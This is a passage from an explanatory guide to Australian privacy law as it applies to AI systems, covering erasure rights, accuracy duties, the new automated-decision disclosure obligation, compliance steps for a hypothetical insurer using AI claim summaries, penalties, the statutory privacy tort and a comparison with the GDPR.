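A platform could refuse a frivolous or vexatious request. It could also keep information that a law requires it to retain, that it strictly needs for a service the person has requested, or that falls within a permitted general or health situation. The most important exception for AI applies where the platform has taken reasonable steps but destruction is still unreasonable or impracticable because it is technically impossible or infeasible. The platform would have to prove that an exception applied. Each exception would cover only the information it applies to, so a developer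 could not justify keeping chat logs on the ground that its model's weights are difficult to change.

Cyber Daily's *Forget about it* (2026) reported that Attorney-General Michelle Rowland defended the reforms by saying almost four in five Australians feel they have little or no control over how organisations collect or use their information. A right to erasure would give people some of that control, and the written response would let them challenge a refusal. The thresholds would limit these obligations to companies large enough to meet them.

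Nicole Henry of Fortinet, which sells security products, welcomed the reforms but told Cyber Daily that AI makes it harder to see "what meaningful erasure actually looks like", because information can recur across training data, prompts, models and outputs. She said the right to erasure would mean very little if a platform could not find the information. Her point is sound, though Fortinet benefits when companies worry about this.

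A critic could add that the technical exception is likely to apply to model weights, where people have few other remedies. The government can answer that a developer must first take reasonable steps, which might include filtering its training data, keeping records of its sources and leaving people's data out of the next version. But developers did not choose their training methods to frustrate deletion, so many would probably still qualify for the exception, and the right would mostly cover their logs and datasets.

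The draft also creates a problem for other users because it covers information that "relates to" the person making the request, whoever supplied it, and has no specific exception for information that also relates to someone else. If a woman asks a chatbot for advice about her former husband, he could ask the company to destroy the parts of her conversation about him. The exception for a service the individual has requested would not protect her, because the individual is the person seeking destruction, in this case her former husband.

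## Accuracy and automated decisions

Under APP 10, an organisation that collects personal information must take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate, complete and current. When the organisation uses or discloses the information, it must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is also relevant to the purpose. APP 10 applies earlier than correction under APP 13, which usually begins after an error has reached someone's file.

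The accuracy principle, as set out in the OAIC's *Privacy fact sheet 17* (2014), requires an organisation to take such steps "(if any)" as are reasonable, so sometimes it need not take any. The OAIC accepts this where information comes from a source known to be reliable, such as the person concerned, but a language model is not such a source.

An AI summary is inaccurate if it attributes one driver's injury to the other, and out of date if retrieval finds an old diagnosis but misses the letter that later ruled it out. It is incomplete if it leaves out the doctor's doubts. A summary of a burst pipe claim that mentions the customer's depression may be accurate, but the depression is irrelevant to the claim.

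An AI model generates likely text, which may still be false about the person it describes. In its deployer guide, the OAIC therefore expects organisations to record generated statements about people as probabilistic outputs, not as established facts.

Adding "probably" to the sentence would not achieve this, because the model's probabilities concern which words tend to follow other words, not the chance that a claimant is ill. It would be more useful to record that a model generated the statement, when it did so, which documents it used and whether anyone has checked the result.

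The OAIC also warns that disclaimers and human checks may not be enough when a decision has serious consequences.

### A summary that invents an illness

Suppose a customer collapses on holiday and claims A$18,000 in hospital bills on her travel insurance. Her doctor's letter mentions that her father had heart disease. The model's summary lists heart disease as a condition she had before she bought the policy. The policy excludes undisclosed illnesses, so the handler refuses the claim.

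APP 10 probably applied when the insurer saved the summary, and it applied again when the handler relied on it. The false statement alone does not prove a breach, because the error may have occurred even though the insurer took reasonable steps.

A notice on every summary that "AI can make mistakes" would be a weak step, because it gives the handler no more reason to doubt the summary with the invented illness than an accurate one. Having a person make the final decision is not much better if that person reads only the summary, since the invented illness looks like any other medical history.

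Even careful checking leaves errors when there are many files. If the model wrongly adds an illness to one in every 200 summaries and handlers catch four out of five of these errors, an insurer that summarises 20,000 claims a year will still have 20 files a year that record an illness the claimant never had. These rates are illustrative, but the insurer could measure its own by comparing a sample of summaries with the original files.

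Checking would be more effective if it concentrated on decisions that hurt people. The software could link each medical statement to the passage it came from, and the insurer could require handlers to read that passage before refusing or reducing a claim on medical grounds. The insurer could also tell the claimant about the supposed illness before making a final decision. If only 600 of the 20,000 claims face refusal on medical grounds, these checks would take little of the time that the summaries save. They would not catch a summary that wrongly leaves out an illness, so the insurer would still need the sample.

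### The new duty to disclose automated decisions

The claimant may never learn that a model had anything to do with her refusal. From 10 December 2026, APPs 1.7 to 1.9 address part of this problem by requiring an entity to describe certain automated decisions in its privacy policy. The duty applies if three conditions are all met, according to the text in the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an Issues Paper published for consultation on 18 May:

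1. The entity has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
2. It is reasonable to expect the decision to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that individual in making the decision or doing the related thing.

The policy must then set out the kinds of personal information that such programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. The OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) explains that the duty covers decisions made from 10 December, even if the program or the data is older. For example, an insurer that still uses fraud software installed in 2021 to make such decisions has to include it.

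**Arranging for a program.** The duty to disclose falls on the entity responsible for having the program make or assist the decision, which may not be the entity that runs it. A company that buys an AI system to rank job applicants has arranged for the program to do so. A company that develops and hosts software to approve customers' applications, but does not use the software itself, may only be operating it. The insurer therefore has to make the disclosure about its summaries, even though the model runs on the provider's machines.

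The OAIC also gives the example of an employer that "permits or directs" staff to use a chatbot to draft performance assessments that determine promotions. If a claims handler secretly uses a public chatbot that the insurer has banned, the insurer could argue that it never arranged for its use. That argument is much weaker if managers know about the practice and tolerate it.

The Explanatory Memorandum, the government's official commentary on the 2024 Act, treats a program's contribution as substantial if it is "a key factor" in a person's decision, and as direct if it has a direct connection with making the decision. In one OAIC example, a spreadsheet scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and staff rely heavily on the score when deciding whom to call back first. That contribution is both substantial and direct. In another, a spreadsheet works out a person's age from their date of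 birth, which may be directly related to a decision but does not contribute substantially to it.

To be significant, an effect must be more than trivial, and it may be good or bad. Refusing or failing to decide counts as making a decision. APP 1.9 lists decisions about statutory benefits, contractual rights and access to significant services as examples of decisions that may affect rights or interests, but not every such decision has a significant effect. Refusing to pay A$60 for a lost umbrella affects a contractual right but may not matter much, while the same amount could matter a lot to someone with no money for food. The OAIC accepts that an effect may be significant for a child or a vulnerable person even when it would not be for others.

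The last condition, that the program uses personal information, will usually be easy to satisfy in claims work. It would exclude a program that raised every customer's premium by 4% based only on the insurer's total costs, because the program would use no information about any individual.

### Borderline cases

The Issues Paper left several difficult cases unresolved. The OAIC published its guidance on 30 September, and HopgoodGanim Lawyers have described how the guidance deals with some of them.

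The Issues Paper describes a fictional aged-care agency whose staff use a chatbot called GPTea to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend whether they are eligible for support. A person always makes the final decision. In May the OAIC asked whether the chatbot's role was substantially and directly related to that decision. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers, the September position is that human involvement does not automatically take a system outside the duty, which may apply where recommendations, rankings or assessments substantially influence the person deciding. GPTea would therefore very likely be covered. The firm gives a similar example, a tool that recommends annual bonuses for a manager to approve.

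A score that staff are free to ignore is harder to classify. In May the OAIC proposed five possible factors: reliance on the output, whether a human can override it and is likely to, whether it is advisory, how explainable it is, and how far it is built into the workflow. In their account of the September guidance, HopgoodGanim Lawyers mention reliance, override and integration as relevant factors. So a written rule that handlers may ignore a fraud score will carry little weight if they almost never ignore it.

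Claims handlers might follow the score in 98% of claims because most claims are easy and they would have reached the same answer without it. A high rate of agreement is therefore not conclusive evidence that the score is a key factor in their decisions. The insurer could hide the score from handlers in a random sample of claims and compare those decisions with decisions made with the score visible. A large difference would be good evidence that the score is a key factor.

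The Governance Institute (2026) asked the OAIC to adopt the European guidelines' definition of human involvement, under which a reviewer must have real authority to change the decision. This definition would help identify reviewers who merely approve whatever the program recommends. It could also mislead, because the Australian duty can apply even when the human involvement is genuine. A reviewer with full authority to overrule a score may still give it more weight than anything else in the file.

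The job advertisement case remains the least clear. An engineering firm advertises on a job site, which promotes the advertisement mainly to men because most of the firm's engineers are men, so a female graduate never sees it. The OAIC asked whether this was a "decision". In HopgoodGanim Lawyers' account, the recruitment examples are shortlisting applicants, assessing performance, and recommending promotions or pay, and none involves advertising.

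There is a good argument that the duty applies, because APP 1.9 covers failing to do something, the program used the graduate's gender, and, according to the Explanatory Memorandum, targeted advertising can have a significant effect if it limits access to jobs. It is less clear who arranged for the program. The firm bought the advertising, but the site chose the method and uses it to run its own business, so both may have to disclose it. Disclosing the practice would not make it lawful under anti-discrimination law.

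Between May and September, the OAIC went from asking about human oversight to taking a fairly firm position that oversight alone is not enough. It seems to have been less precise about prices. The Issues Paper described a bookseller that charged a customer in a wealthy postcode A$100 and his friend in a country town A$35, and asked what percentage difference would be significant. HopgoodGanim Lawyers refer to different prices for "significant goods or services" but give no percentage. Under that wording, home insurance may qualify, but a novel probably does not.

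The OAIC's one-line summary of the September resources refers to programs that "make or inform" significant decisions. Almost any document in a file informs a decision, so this wording is looser than the Act, which requires a substantial and direct relationship to the decision.

### The insurer's claims summaries

The insurer has arranged for the model to write the summaries, and the model uses each claimant's personal information to do so. A decision to refuse A$18,000 in hospital bills plainly affects a claimant's contractual rights significantly. The remaining issue is whether a summary that makes no recommendation is substantially and directly related to that decision.

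HopgoodGanim Lawyers explain that summarising a document generally falls outside the duty unless someone uses the output to make or substantially inform a significant decision. The insurer's handlers do use it that way. They read the summary to avoid reading the whole file, so it largely determines which facts they consider. The insurer could argue that a summary only helps handlers find the relevant documents, and this would be persuasive if they routinely opened those documents. But the insurer bought the system to reduce reading time, which weakens the argument.

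Other programs in the same claims department need separate answers.

| Program | Role in the decision | Disclosure in the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model summarises a file for the handler deciding the claim | Probably a key factor | Probably required |
| Software pays simple claims without human involvement | Makes the decision alone | Required if the payments are significant for claimants |
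| A fraud score sends a claim to investigators | Probably a key factor in a decision that may delay payment | Probably required |
| A spreadsheet calculates a claimant's age | Direct but not substantial | Not required |
| A model drafts a letter after the handler has decided | None | Not required |

Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) advises entities to map every program they use in decisions, including products from other companies. This seems necessary for an insurer, because a supplier could add a scoring feature to software that previously only stored files.

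For the summaries, the insurer's privacy policy could contain the following:

> We use a generative AI program to summarise claims files. The program uses claimants' identity and contact details, policy and claims histories, financial information, and health information, including medical reports. Our staff rely on these summaries when they decide whether to accept a claim and how much to pay.

This describes the kinds of information and decisions. If the software also paid small claims automatically, the insurer would have to add that as a decision the software makes alone. A statement that the insurer "may use AI to improve customer service" would describe neither the information nor the decisions, and defective policies can lead to fines. The insurer does not have to publish the model's code or its fraud thresholds, because the duty does not cover commercial-in-confidence information.

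### What the duty does not give

A claimant who reads the policy will learn that staff rely on AI summaries, but not that her own summary contains an illness she never had. The OAIC acknowledges that the duty includes no obligation to notify individuals and no right to request information about a decision or contest it. HopgoodGanim Lawyers point out that it also gives people no general right to have a human review the decision.

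She may still be able to find the error by requesting the summary under APP 12. She could then have it corrected under APP 13, although the correction would not itself reverse the refusal. The General Insurance Code of Practice also lets customers see the information their insurer relied on in handling a claim. But she has to suspect a problem before she uses any of these rights, and most people who receive a refusal do not consider whether a language model misread a document.

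### Whether people should have stronger rights

Western Australia already goes further than federal law. Since 1 July 2026, entities covered by the state's new privacy statute have had to notify people when they use automation and personal information to make significant decisions about them. These entities must also explain on request how they use the automation, and let people ask for human intervention. European and Californian law also have rules on automated decisions. The 2023 review of the federal Act proposed a right to request meaningful information about such decisions, but the 2024 Act did not create one.

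The OAIC's research found that 89% of Australians think they should have a right to know when their personal information is used in an automated decision that could affect them. This finding supports notifying people individually more than it supports disclosure through privacy policies, which few people read. It provides little evidence about human review. People also tend to favour a new right when they aren't told about its drawbacks.

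General publication may also not be enough by itself. Freedom of information law already requires federal agencies to publish information about how they make decisions. In October 2025 the OAIC examined 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions and found that only four (17%) disclosed doing so. Another two were probably using automation without disclosing it. The OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 used it. Some may not have, so the review doesn't show that 19 agencies broke the rules, but it does show that outsiders could find out little about agencies' use of automation.

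Businesses worry most about how much a stronger right would cover. According to MLex's *Australian businesses seek clarity on scope of obligations in ADM guidance*, they asked the OAIC for a risk-based approach and warned against an overly broad interpretation. If everyone affected by a spreadsheet formula or a favourable decision could demand an explanation and a review, a company's staff might have to reconsider claims it had already paid in full. Detailed explanations of fraud scores could also help dishonest claimants avoid detection.

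Explanations are a particular problem with language models. If the insurer asked the model why it had written that the claimant had heart disease, the model would generate a plausible reason that might have nothing to do with how it produced the sentence. A useful right to an explanation would therefore have to cover the evidence in the file and the handler's reasons, not the model's explanation.

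Opponents can add that human review may become a formality, and that customers already have remedies. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free dispute service, can consider many complaints about insurers. The argument about remedies is fair for insurance, but job applicants rejected by a private employer's software have no equivalent service.

Most of the objections are to a right that applies to every automated decision. They are much weaker against a right limited to people whom a decision seriously disadvantages, with a notice in the refusal letter and a review by someone who must read the original documents. In the travel claim, that reviewer would see from the doctor's letter that it was the father who had heart disease. The new privacy policy could be complete and accurate without correcting the mistake.

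## What an organisation must do, and what failure costs

The insurer cannot write an accurate privacy policy until it has decided what its AI system will do, which data the system will use and who will receive that data. The table lists the work in order, from the first proposal to the system's shutdown.

| Step | APP | Evidence a regulator would ask for | Law or best practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
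| Decide whether the task needs personal information | 3, 6 | A dated note of the purpose, and why fictional or de-identified data would not do | The limits on collection and use are law; the note is best practice |
| Assess the privacy impact | 1 | The assessment, the changes that followed, and who accepted the remaining risk | Best practice for companies; law for federal agencies with high-risk projects |
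| Question the vendor | 8, 10, 11 | Written answers, audit reports and follow-up questions | Reasonable steps are law; no rule fixes the questions |
| Agree contract terms | 6, 8, 11 | The signed contract and a record of the account settings | The OAIC generally expects a contract for overseas disclosures; the Act prescribes no clauses |
| Limit and log access | 6, 11 | Permission lists, logs, and the name of whoever reviews them | Law, though the right controls depend on the circumstances |
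| Update notices and the privacy policy | 1, 5 | Dated versions, and an inventory of the programs they describe | Law |
| Set staff rules and train people | 1, 11 | The rules, attendance records, and action on violations | Organisational measures are law; keeping personal information out of public tools is best practice |
| Test before launch | 10, 11 | Test files, error rates and fixes | Reasonable steps are law; the method is open |
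| Monitor the live system | 1, 10, 11 | Regular samples, incident records and dates of reviews | Reasonable steps are law; the OAIC recommends regular audits |
| Answer access and correction requests | 12, 13 | A log of requests, replies and dates | Law |
| Prepare for a breach | 11 | A plan that names people, and a record of a rehearsal | Assessing and notifying breaches is law; no provision expressly requires a written plan |
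| Retire the system | 11 | Confirmation of deletion, and a list of closed accounts | Law, once the insurer no longer needs the information |

The OAIC covers part of this sequence in two short checklists. *Privacy considerations when using commercially available AI products* is for deployers. *Privacy considerations when developing or training generative AI models* would apply to the insurer only if it fine-tuned a model. Both are useful for a first meeting, but the deployer checklist has no section on overseas disclosure (APP 8), security (APP 11), access (APP 12) or correction (APP 13), so an insurer could tick every box and still breach those principles.

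### The privacy impact assessment

A privacy impact assessment is a written study of how a project will affect people's privacy and what the organisation will change in response. The insurer would follow one claims file from its database to the provider and back, and list who could see it at each point. It would then compare each step with the APPs and decide what to fix. If it found the retrieval software sending bank details with every medical report, for example, the assessment should record who will remove them and by when.

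Federal agencies must carry out an assessment for projects with a high privacy risk. The OAIC can also direct an agency to complete one, according to its *Privacy Folder*, a set of briefing notes from November 2025. Private companies have no equivalent duty, but APP 1 requires them to take reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that ensure compliance. An insurer that let a model read its customers' medical reports without any assessment would have little evidence that it had taken those steps.

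The insurer should do the assessment before it signs a contract. Once it has signed for three years, an assessment can do little more than describe the risks it has accepted. The insurer should also reopen the assessment when the system or its use changes, for example when the provider replaces the model or someone proposes a new use for the summaries.

### Questions for the vendor and terms for the contract

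OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) recommends that state bodies read its guidance on outside providers before they buy a tool. The advice suits private companies too, because a customer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract.

The insurer should ask where the model runs, who can read prompts and in what circumstances, how the provider tested the product on similar documents, and what happened in any past security incident. It should also ask which contract clause supports each answer. A salesperson's assurance that "we never look at your data" is worth little if the terms allow staff to review flagged prompts.

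Six terms matter most:

- **No training on inputs.** The ban should cover prompts, outputs and uploaded files. It should also cover conversations that staff send through a feedback button, which some standard terms treat separately.
- **A retention period.** The contract should give a number of days for logs and backups, and list any exceptions, such as longer storage of prompts flagged for misuse.
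- **Control over sub-processors.** This European term means the provider's own subcontractors that handle the data. The insurer needs their names and locations, the same restrictions on each of them, and notice before the provider adds another.
- **Breach notice.** A deadline of 24 or 48 hours from the first suspicion would leave the insurer time to investigate. The provider should have to identify whose prompts the breach involved.
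- **Audit.** A large provider may refuse inspections, but it can supply independent audit reports each year and answer questions about them.
- **Deletion.** At the end of the contract the provider should delete prompts, indexes and any model it fine-tuned for the insurer, and confirm this in writing.

The Act does not list these clauses, but they help the insurer show that it took reasonable steps under APPs 8 and 11, and help keep the provider within the purposes that APP 6 permits. If the provider refuses a clause, the insurer can sometimes reduce the risk by sending less information. For instance, an insurer that cannot get an audit right might remove names and policy numbers from its prompts. If the provider insists on a right to train on medical reports, no such change is enough, and the insurer should look for another provider.

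The organisation also has to check that its account settings match the contract. An administrator may be able to change the settings for training, retention and web search, so a dated record of them is better evidence than the contract alone.

### Staff rules and the workplace guidance

On 4 December 2025 the OAIC published *GenAI tools in the workplace*, guidance written by Natalie Le, one of its directors. It lists ChatGPT, Grammarly, Claude, Copilot and Gemini among the popular public tools. Several of these also come in business versions with different terms, so the insurer's rule should name the version and the login. Staff told only that "Copilot is approved" could use the wrong one.

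Under the guidance described in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published guidance regarding Generative AI*, businesses should carry out privacy impact assessments, write internal policies, limit uploads of personal information into public tools where the risk is high, educate staff, and manage the privacy settings on their organisational licences.

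Bright Law's *GenAI and privacy case study* describes CarCover, a fictional company in the guidance. An employee uploads a customer's financial hardship application to ChatGPT, against company policy. The application includes details of the customer's health and family. ChatGPT's summary understates important parts of it, CarCover refuses the application, and the customer suffers financially and emotionally. To make this less likely, the OAIC recommends that organisations have an internal policy on generative AI and discuss it in staff training.

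That is sound advice, but CarCover already had a policy and the employee ignored it. A rule requiring staff to read the original application before refusing it would have helped the customer even if nobody had detected the upload.

Training works best with examples from people's own jobs. Claims handlers could check a flawed summary against a realistic medical report to find the error. Managers need separate training, because they decide whether a shortcut becomes normal practice.

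### From testing to retirement

Testing can breach the APPs if the insurer loads thousands of real claims into an unapproved system. The insurer should start with fictional files that contain known traps, such as a father's illness in a daughter's medical history, a withdrawn diagnosis or a hidden instruction. If these tests go well, it can test with a small set of real claims under the same contract, permissions and logging as the finished system.

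To be 95% confident that the model invents an illness in fewer than one in 200 summaries, the insurer would need about 600 randomly chosen summaries without such an error. Fifty summaries without one would still be consistent with an error rate of almost 6%. The insurer should therefore keep checking samples after launch and repeat the fictional tests whenever the provider changes the model.

The deployer checklist recommends ongoing monitoring and regular audits to confirm that a system works as intended. For the insurer, this means comparing summaries with files, reviewing unusual searches and checking that former employees have lost access. It also means reading the provider's notices about new features and subcontractors, which can easily go to an unmonitored inbox.

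The breach plan should name the person who can switch the system off at a weekend and the provider's emergency contact. At present, a written plan serves mainly as evidence that the organisation took reasonable steps under APP 11. Mallesons' *Seeking to strike the right balance* (2026) explains that the 2026 draft Bill would expressly require entities to have practices, procedures and systems for responding to breaches. Entities would also have to take reasonable steps to reduce the harm from a breach, even if it was not serious enough to notify.

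When the insurer retires the system, it should cancel the software's access keys, delete the index and logs it no longer needs, and obtain the provider's confirmation. It should not delete everything automatically, because a summary that a handler relied on to refuse a claim is part of the history of that decision, which the claimant may still dispute. According to Mallesons, the draft Bill would require an entity to consider destroying information before settling on de-identification.

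### How a smaller organisation can do the same

A two-doctor practice that buys an AI note-taker has the same duties but no privacy team. It could answer the deployer checklist on two pages, adding its own questions on security, overseas access and deletion. It could compare the standard terms of three products instead of negotiating a contract, and reject any product that trains on recordings. One doctor could approve the settings, test the product on a few mock consultations, and schedule a monthly check of a sample of notes. The breach plan might be one page of phone numbers and deadlines.

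The practice can save less on other tasks, because it must still obtain valid consent from patients, give them a clear notice, keep its privacy policy accurate and give prompt notification of any eligible breach. Its small size affects which security steps are reasonable, but the sensitivity of medical recordings raises the standard. If it cannot find a product with acceptable terms, it can type the notes instead, which is lawful and cheap.

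### The penalty tiers

The maximum penalty for a company depends on how serious the breach is. The last column assumes that the insurer is not listed on a stock exchange and receives A$1,500 a year from each of its 400,000 customers, a turnover of A$600 million.

| Type of breach | Maximum for a company | The insurer's maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious interference with privacy | The greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit or, if a court cannot value the benefit, 30% of adjusted turnover | A$180 million on turnover for 12 months |
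| Other interference with privacy | A$3.3 million | A$3.3 million |
| Listed failings, such as a defective privacy policy, in court | A$330,000 | A$330,000 |
| The same failings, by infringement notice | A$66,000 if listed on a stock exchange, otherwise A$19,800 | A$19,800 |

The penalty amounts below the top tier come from Clifford Chance's *Spotlight on data protection regulatory risks in Australia* (January 2026). They are multiples of a federal penalty unit that was due to rise with inflation in July 2026, so the maximum for a later breach may be somewhat higher.

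Under section 13G of the Act, the turnover figure applies only if the court cannot determine the benefit from the breach. Cybercraft, a security business, makes a common simplification when it describes the top maximum as the greatest of three amounts. If the insurer had saved A$4 million by skipping security work, and a court could establish this, three times the benefit would be A$12 million, so the maximum would be the higher fixed amount of A$50 million. If the court could not value the benefit, the maximum would be 30% of the insurer's A$600 million adjusted turnover, or A$180 million. If a breach lasts longer than a year, adjusted turnover covers the whole period, so the maximum for a two-year breach would be about A$360 million. Adjusted turnover also includes related companies' sales, which could raise the maximum further if the insurer belongs to a large group.

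These are maximums for one contravention. If a breach affected all the insurer's customers and the court counted one contravention per person, as in the Australian Clinical Labs case, the theoretical maximum would be A$72 trillion. The A$5.8 million penalty in that case is a better guide to what courts impose, although the court set it under an older, much lower maximum.

A penalty may be a small part of the total cost. The OAIC cites IBM's estimate that a data breach cost Australian businesses an average of A$4.26 million in 2024. IBM sells security services, and costs vary enormously between breaches, but the insurer would face many of these costs even if the regulator took no action.

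The OAIC can also order compensation without going to court. In January 2025 it found that the head of Services Australia, the federal benefits agency, had breached APPs 6, 10 and 11 in a case where one person's sensitive information had become mixed with other people's. The OAIC lists the remedies as compensation for non-economic loss, a written apology and specified steps. An insurer whose model repeatedly merged the records of two claimants with similar names could face the same kind of complaint.

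### The privacy policy sweep and the first notices

In January 2026 the OAIC began its first compliance sweep, in which it compared the privacy policies of about 60 entities with APP 1.4, which lists what a privacy policy must contain. ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, reported that the sweep covered six sectors that collect information in person, including pharmacies and property businesses.

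Crotty (2026), in *Agencies on notice as privacy watchdog cracks down on personal data handling*, reports that the OAIC chose businesses by size and location and focused on high-profile and high-risk ones, including some that had already had a data breach. Because the sample was not random, its failure rate does not represent Australian business as a whole. Neely (2026), in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, says the Privacy Commissioner found non-compliance in "a significant proportion" of the policies.

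On 3 December the OAIC announced its first infringement and compliance notices. An infringement notice is a fine that the recipient can pay without going to court. In a compliance notice, the OAIC specifies what the recipient must do to fix a breach.

Common faults included vague or legalistic language and poor explanations of how businesses collected information in person. Crotty reports that one real estate agent's policy referred to collecting information through "conversations [with] our representatives" but did not say that the agent collected it at open houses, or why.

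The sweep started before the automated decision duty took effect. From 10 December the OAIC can also check for the disclosures that duty requires. Checking takes little effort, because privacy policies are public and a gap in one can be a breach even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. Proving that a policy omits a program may take more work if nobody outside the company knows the program exists. Neely points out that a business needs the same inventory of programs to conclude that it is exempt as to comply.

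The notices only partly support the claim by Maddocks, a law firm, that the sweep was the beginning of "a new era of enforcement". They show that the OAIC will use its new powers on ordinary businesses, but fines of this size will not change how a large insurer designs its AI system. The threat of publicity, a compliance order or a bigger case probably matters more to a large company.

### Suing for a serious invasion of privacy

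Since June 2025 individuals have also been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy under a statutory tort, a civil wrong that Parliament created in the 2024 Act. The claimant must prove five things:

1. The defendant intruded on her seclusion or misused information relating to her.
2. A person in her position would have had a reasonable expectation of privacy.
3. The defendant acted intentionally or recklessly.
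4. The invasion was serious.
5. The public interest in her privacy outweighed any competing public interest.

A plaintiff does not have to prove financial loss. The defendant does not have to be an APP entity, so a small software supplier that the APPs don't cover can still be sued. Defences include consent and lawful authority.

The third requirement protects many companies that suffer a cyberattack, because carelessness does not satisfy it. If a hacker steals claims files through a flaw the insurer should have found, a claimant would struggle to show recklessness. Her case would be stronger if managers knew that the retrieval system was showing psychiatric reports to the whole company and left it running for months to avoid missing a target.

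MinterEllison's *Beyond compliance* warns of class actions and exemplary damages, which courts add to compensation in order to punish a defendant. These risks are real, but their likely cost is still hard to estimate. ACC reports that two cases began shortly after the tort took effect. One of them, *Groth & Groth v The Herald and Weekly Times*, is against a newspaper publisher. Such disputes can depend on press freedom, so the case offers little guidance on AI systems or poor data security.

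The OAIC has no direct role in these claims, although the Information Commissioner may appear with the court's permission. Some people may prefer to sue rather than complain to the regulator, because a complaint can take years. In November 2022 an American Express customer complained that an employee, a former partner, had improperly accessed the customer's information, and alleged that the company's access limits and logging were weak. Three years later, the OAIC had given the parties a preliminary view but no final decision. A court case can also take years, however, and a losing claimant may have to pay the other side's costs.

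### Whether compliance is just paperwork

Much of the evidence in the first table consists of documents, which a company can produce without protecting anyone's privacy. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), an inquiry report by the government's independent economic advisory body, argues that the Privacy Act's rules on consent and notification can become a "tick box" exercise in this way, with businesses meeting the law's requirements but not its purpose. Customers tire of consent requests, companies pay for the process, and privacy may be no better.

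The Productivity Commission estimates that the 10,000 or so affected companies with a turnover of at least A$50 million spend about A$2 billion a year on direct privacy costs, an average of A$200,000 each. It could not estimate the cost for another 267,000 smaller firms. It also suggests that better use of data could be worth about A$13 billion a year, but accepts that changing privacy law alone would probably not deliver all of this. Neither figure measures how much a different law would save, since companies would still need staff to assess projects and secure data.

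In its interim report of August 2025, the Productivity Commission proposed letting businesses meet their obligations through an alternative duty to act in individuals' best interests. The OAIC objected strongly, arguing that without published policies, people could not tell whether a company had chosen the alternative or was breaking the law. It also argued that large companies could explain and defend their own methods more easily than small ones, and that courts might need years to settle what "best interest" meant, as had happened with a similar duty in financial services. The Privacy Commissioner called the proposal "unworkable" if it let companies withhold basic protections.

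Others doubted that it would save money. The Law Society of NSW (2025) was concerned that the Productivity Commission's recommendations might increase the compliance burden. In an article from the University of Technology Sydney (2025), academics argued that privacy's benefits are often "subtle, indirect and long-term" and can themselves raise productivity.

In its final report in December 2025, the Productivity Commission dropped the best interests test and instead recommended a duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, which the OAIC already supported. It still wanted the government to phase out the existing APPs eventually. The 2026 draft Bill adopts the fair and reasonable test and shortens collection notices, but keeps separate duties on security, access and correction.

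The complaint is persuasive for long notices. A claimant gains little from three pages about AI that she must accept before her insurer will pay for a stolen bicycle, and the fines for defective policies may encourage companies to spend more on wording than on access controls. The complaint is much weaker for logs, tests and access lists. A duty based on outcomes works only if someone can observe the outcome. A customer will rarely know that a provider kept her medical report or that a model misread it, and without records the insurer might not know either.

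Under the present law, the insurer can reduce its paperwork by keeping only documents that someone uses. A permission list that an administrator checks each month protects claimants and is good evidence. A 60-page assessment that nobody opens after approval gives claimants little protection and is weak evidence, particularly if the system has changed since.

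## How the GDPR treats the same AI processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law and has applied in the member states since 25 May 2018. It covers nearly everything an organisation can do with personal data, from collection to deletion, and defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It has no general exemption for small businesses or employee records.

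Under Article 3, the GDPR can apply to an Australian company in two ways. It covers data that the company handles in the context of the activities of an EU establishment, such as a branch in Dublin. It also applies to a company with no EU establishment if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A website does not count as an offer just because people in the EU can open it, and citizenship is irrelevant. An Australian insurer would not fall under the GDPR simply because a French citizen living in Melbourne bought a policy or an Australian customer fell ill in Rome.

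If the insurer started selling travel policies online to people living in Ireland, with prices in euros, and used the same language model to summarise their claims, the GDPR would apply to those claims but not to the Australian ones. The insurer would also generally have to appoint a representative in the EU. If it hired an Irish AI provider to process the Australian claims, the provider would have GDPR duties for them, but the insurer would not.

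### A lawful basis for every use

The APPs allow an organisation that has properly collected personal information to use it for the purpose it was collected for, without further justification. Article 6 of the GDPR requires every use to have one of six lawful bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or "legitimate interests". Legitimate interests can be those of the organisation or a third party, unless the person's own interests or rights override them.

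For a lost luggage claim, the insurer might rely on its contract with the customer as the legal basis for processing. But the EU's Court of Justice reads that basis narrowly, and the insurer could settle the claim without a language model. Legitimate interests would be a safer basis. It requires more analysis than APP 6 but is more flexible, because APP 6 has no general exception for an organisation's own interests.

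The rules are stricter for medical reports. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data and other special categories of data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and the insurer also needs a basis under Article 6. Neither a contract nor legitimate interests is one of the exceptions. The insurer could ask for explicit consent, argue that the summary is necessary to establish a legal claim, or look for a national law that lets insurers process health data. In Australia, consent to collect the report can be implied, and the insurer can then use the report for the claim.

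One exception in Article 9 makes the GDPR less strict than Australian law for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. This helps a developer that scrapes a woman's post about her own diabetes, but the exception does not cover a friend's post about her.

Under the GDPR, the test for a new use of personal data is whether it is compatible with the original purpose. The relevant factors include the link between the two purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences and any safeguards. This test differs from APP 6 mainly in form. Searching old medical reports for people who might buy life insurance would fail under both laws.

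### The provider's contract and transfers abroad

The insurer would be the controller of the Irish claims, and its AI provider would be a processor as long as it only followed the insurer's instructions. Article 28 requires a contract between them that obliges the provider to act only on documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, obtain authorisation for subcontractors, help the insurer handle breaches and individuals' requests, accept audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. In Australia, most of these are sensible terms that a customer tries to negotiate rather than legal requirements.

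Under the GDPR, the insurer has a heavier duty, but the provider's duty is arguably lighter because the provider does not need its own lawful basis to process the prompts. If the provider trained on the prompts for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and would need a lawful basis and, for medical reports, an Article 9 exception.

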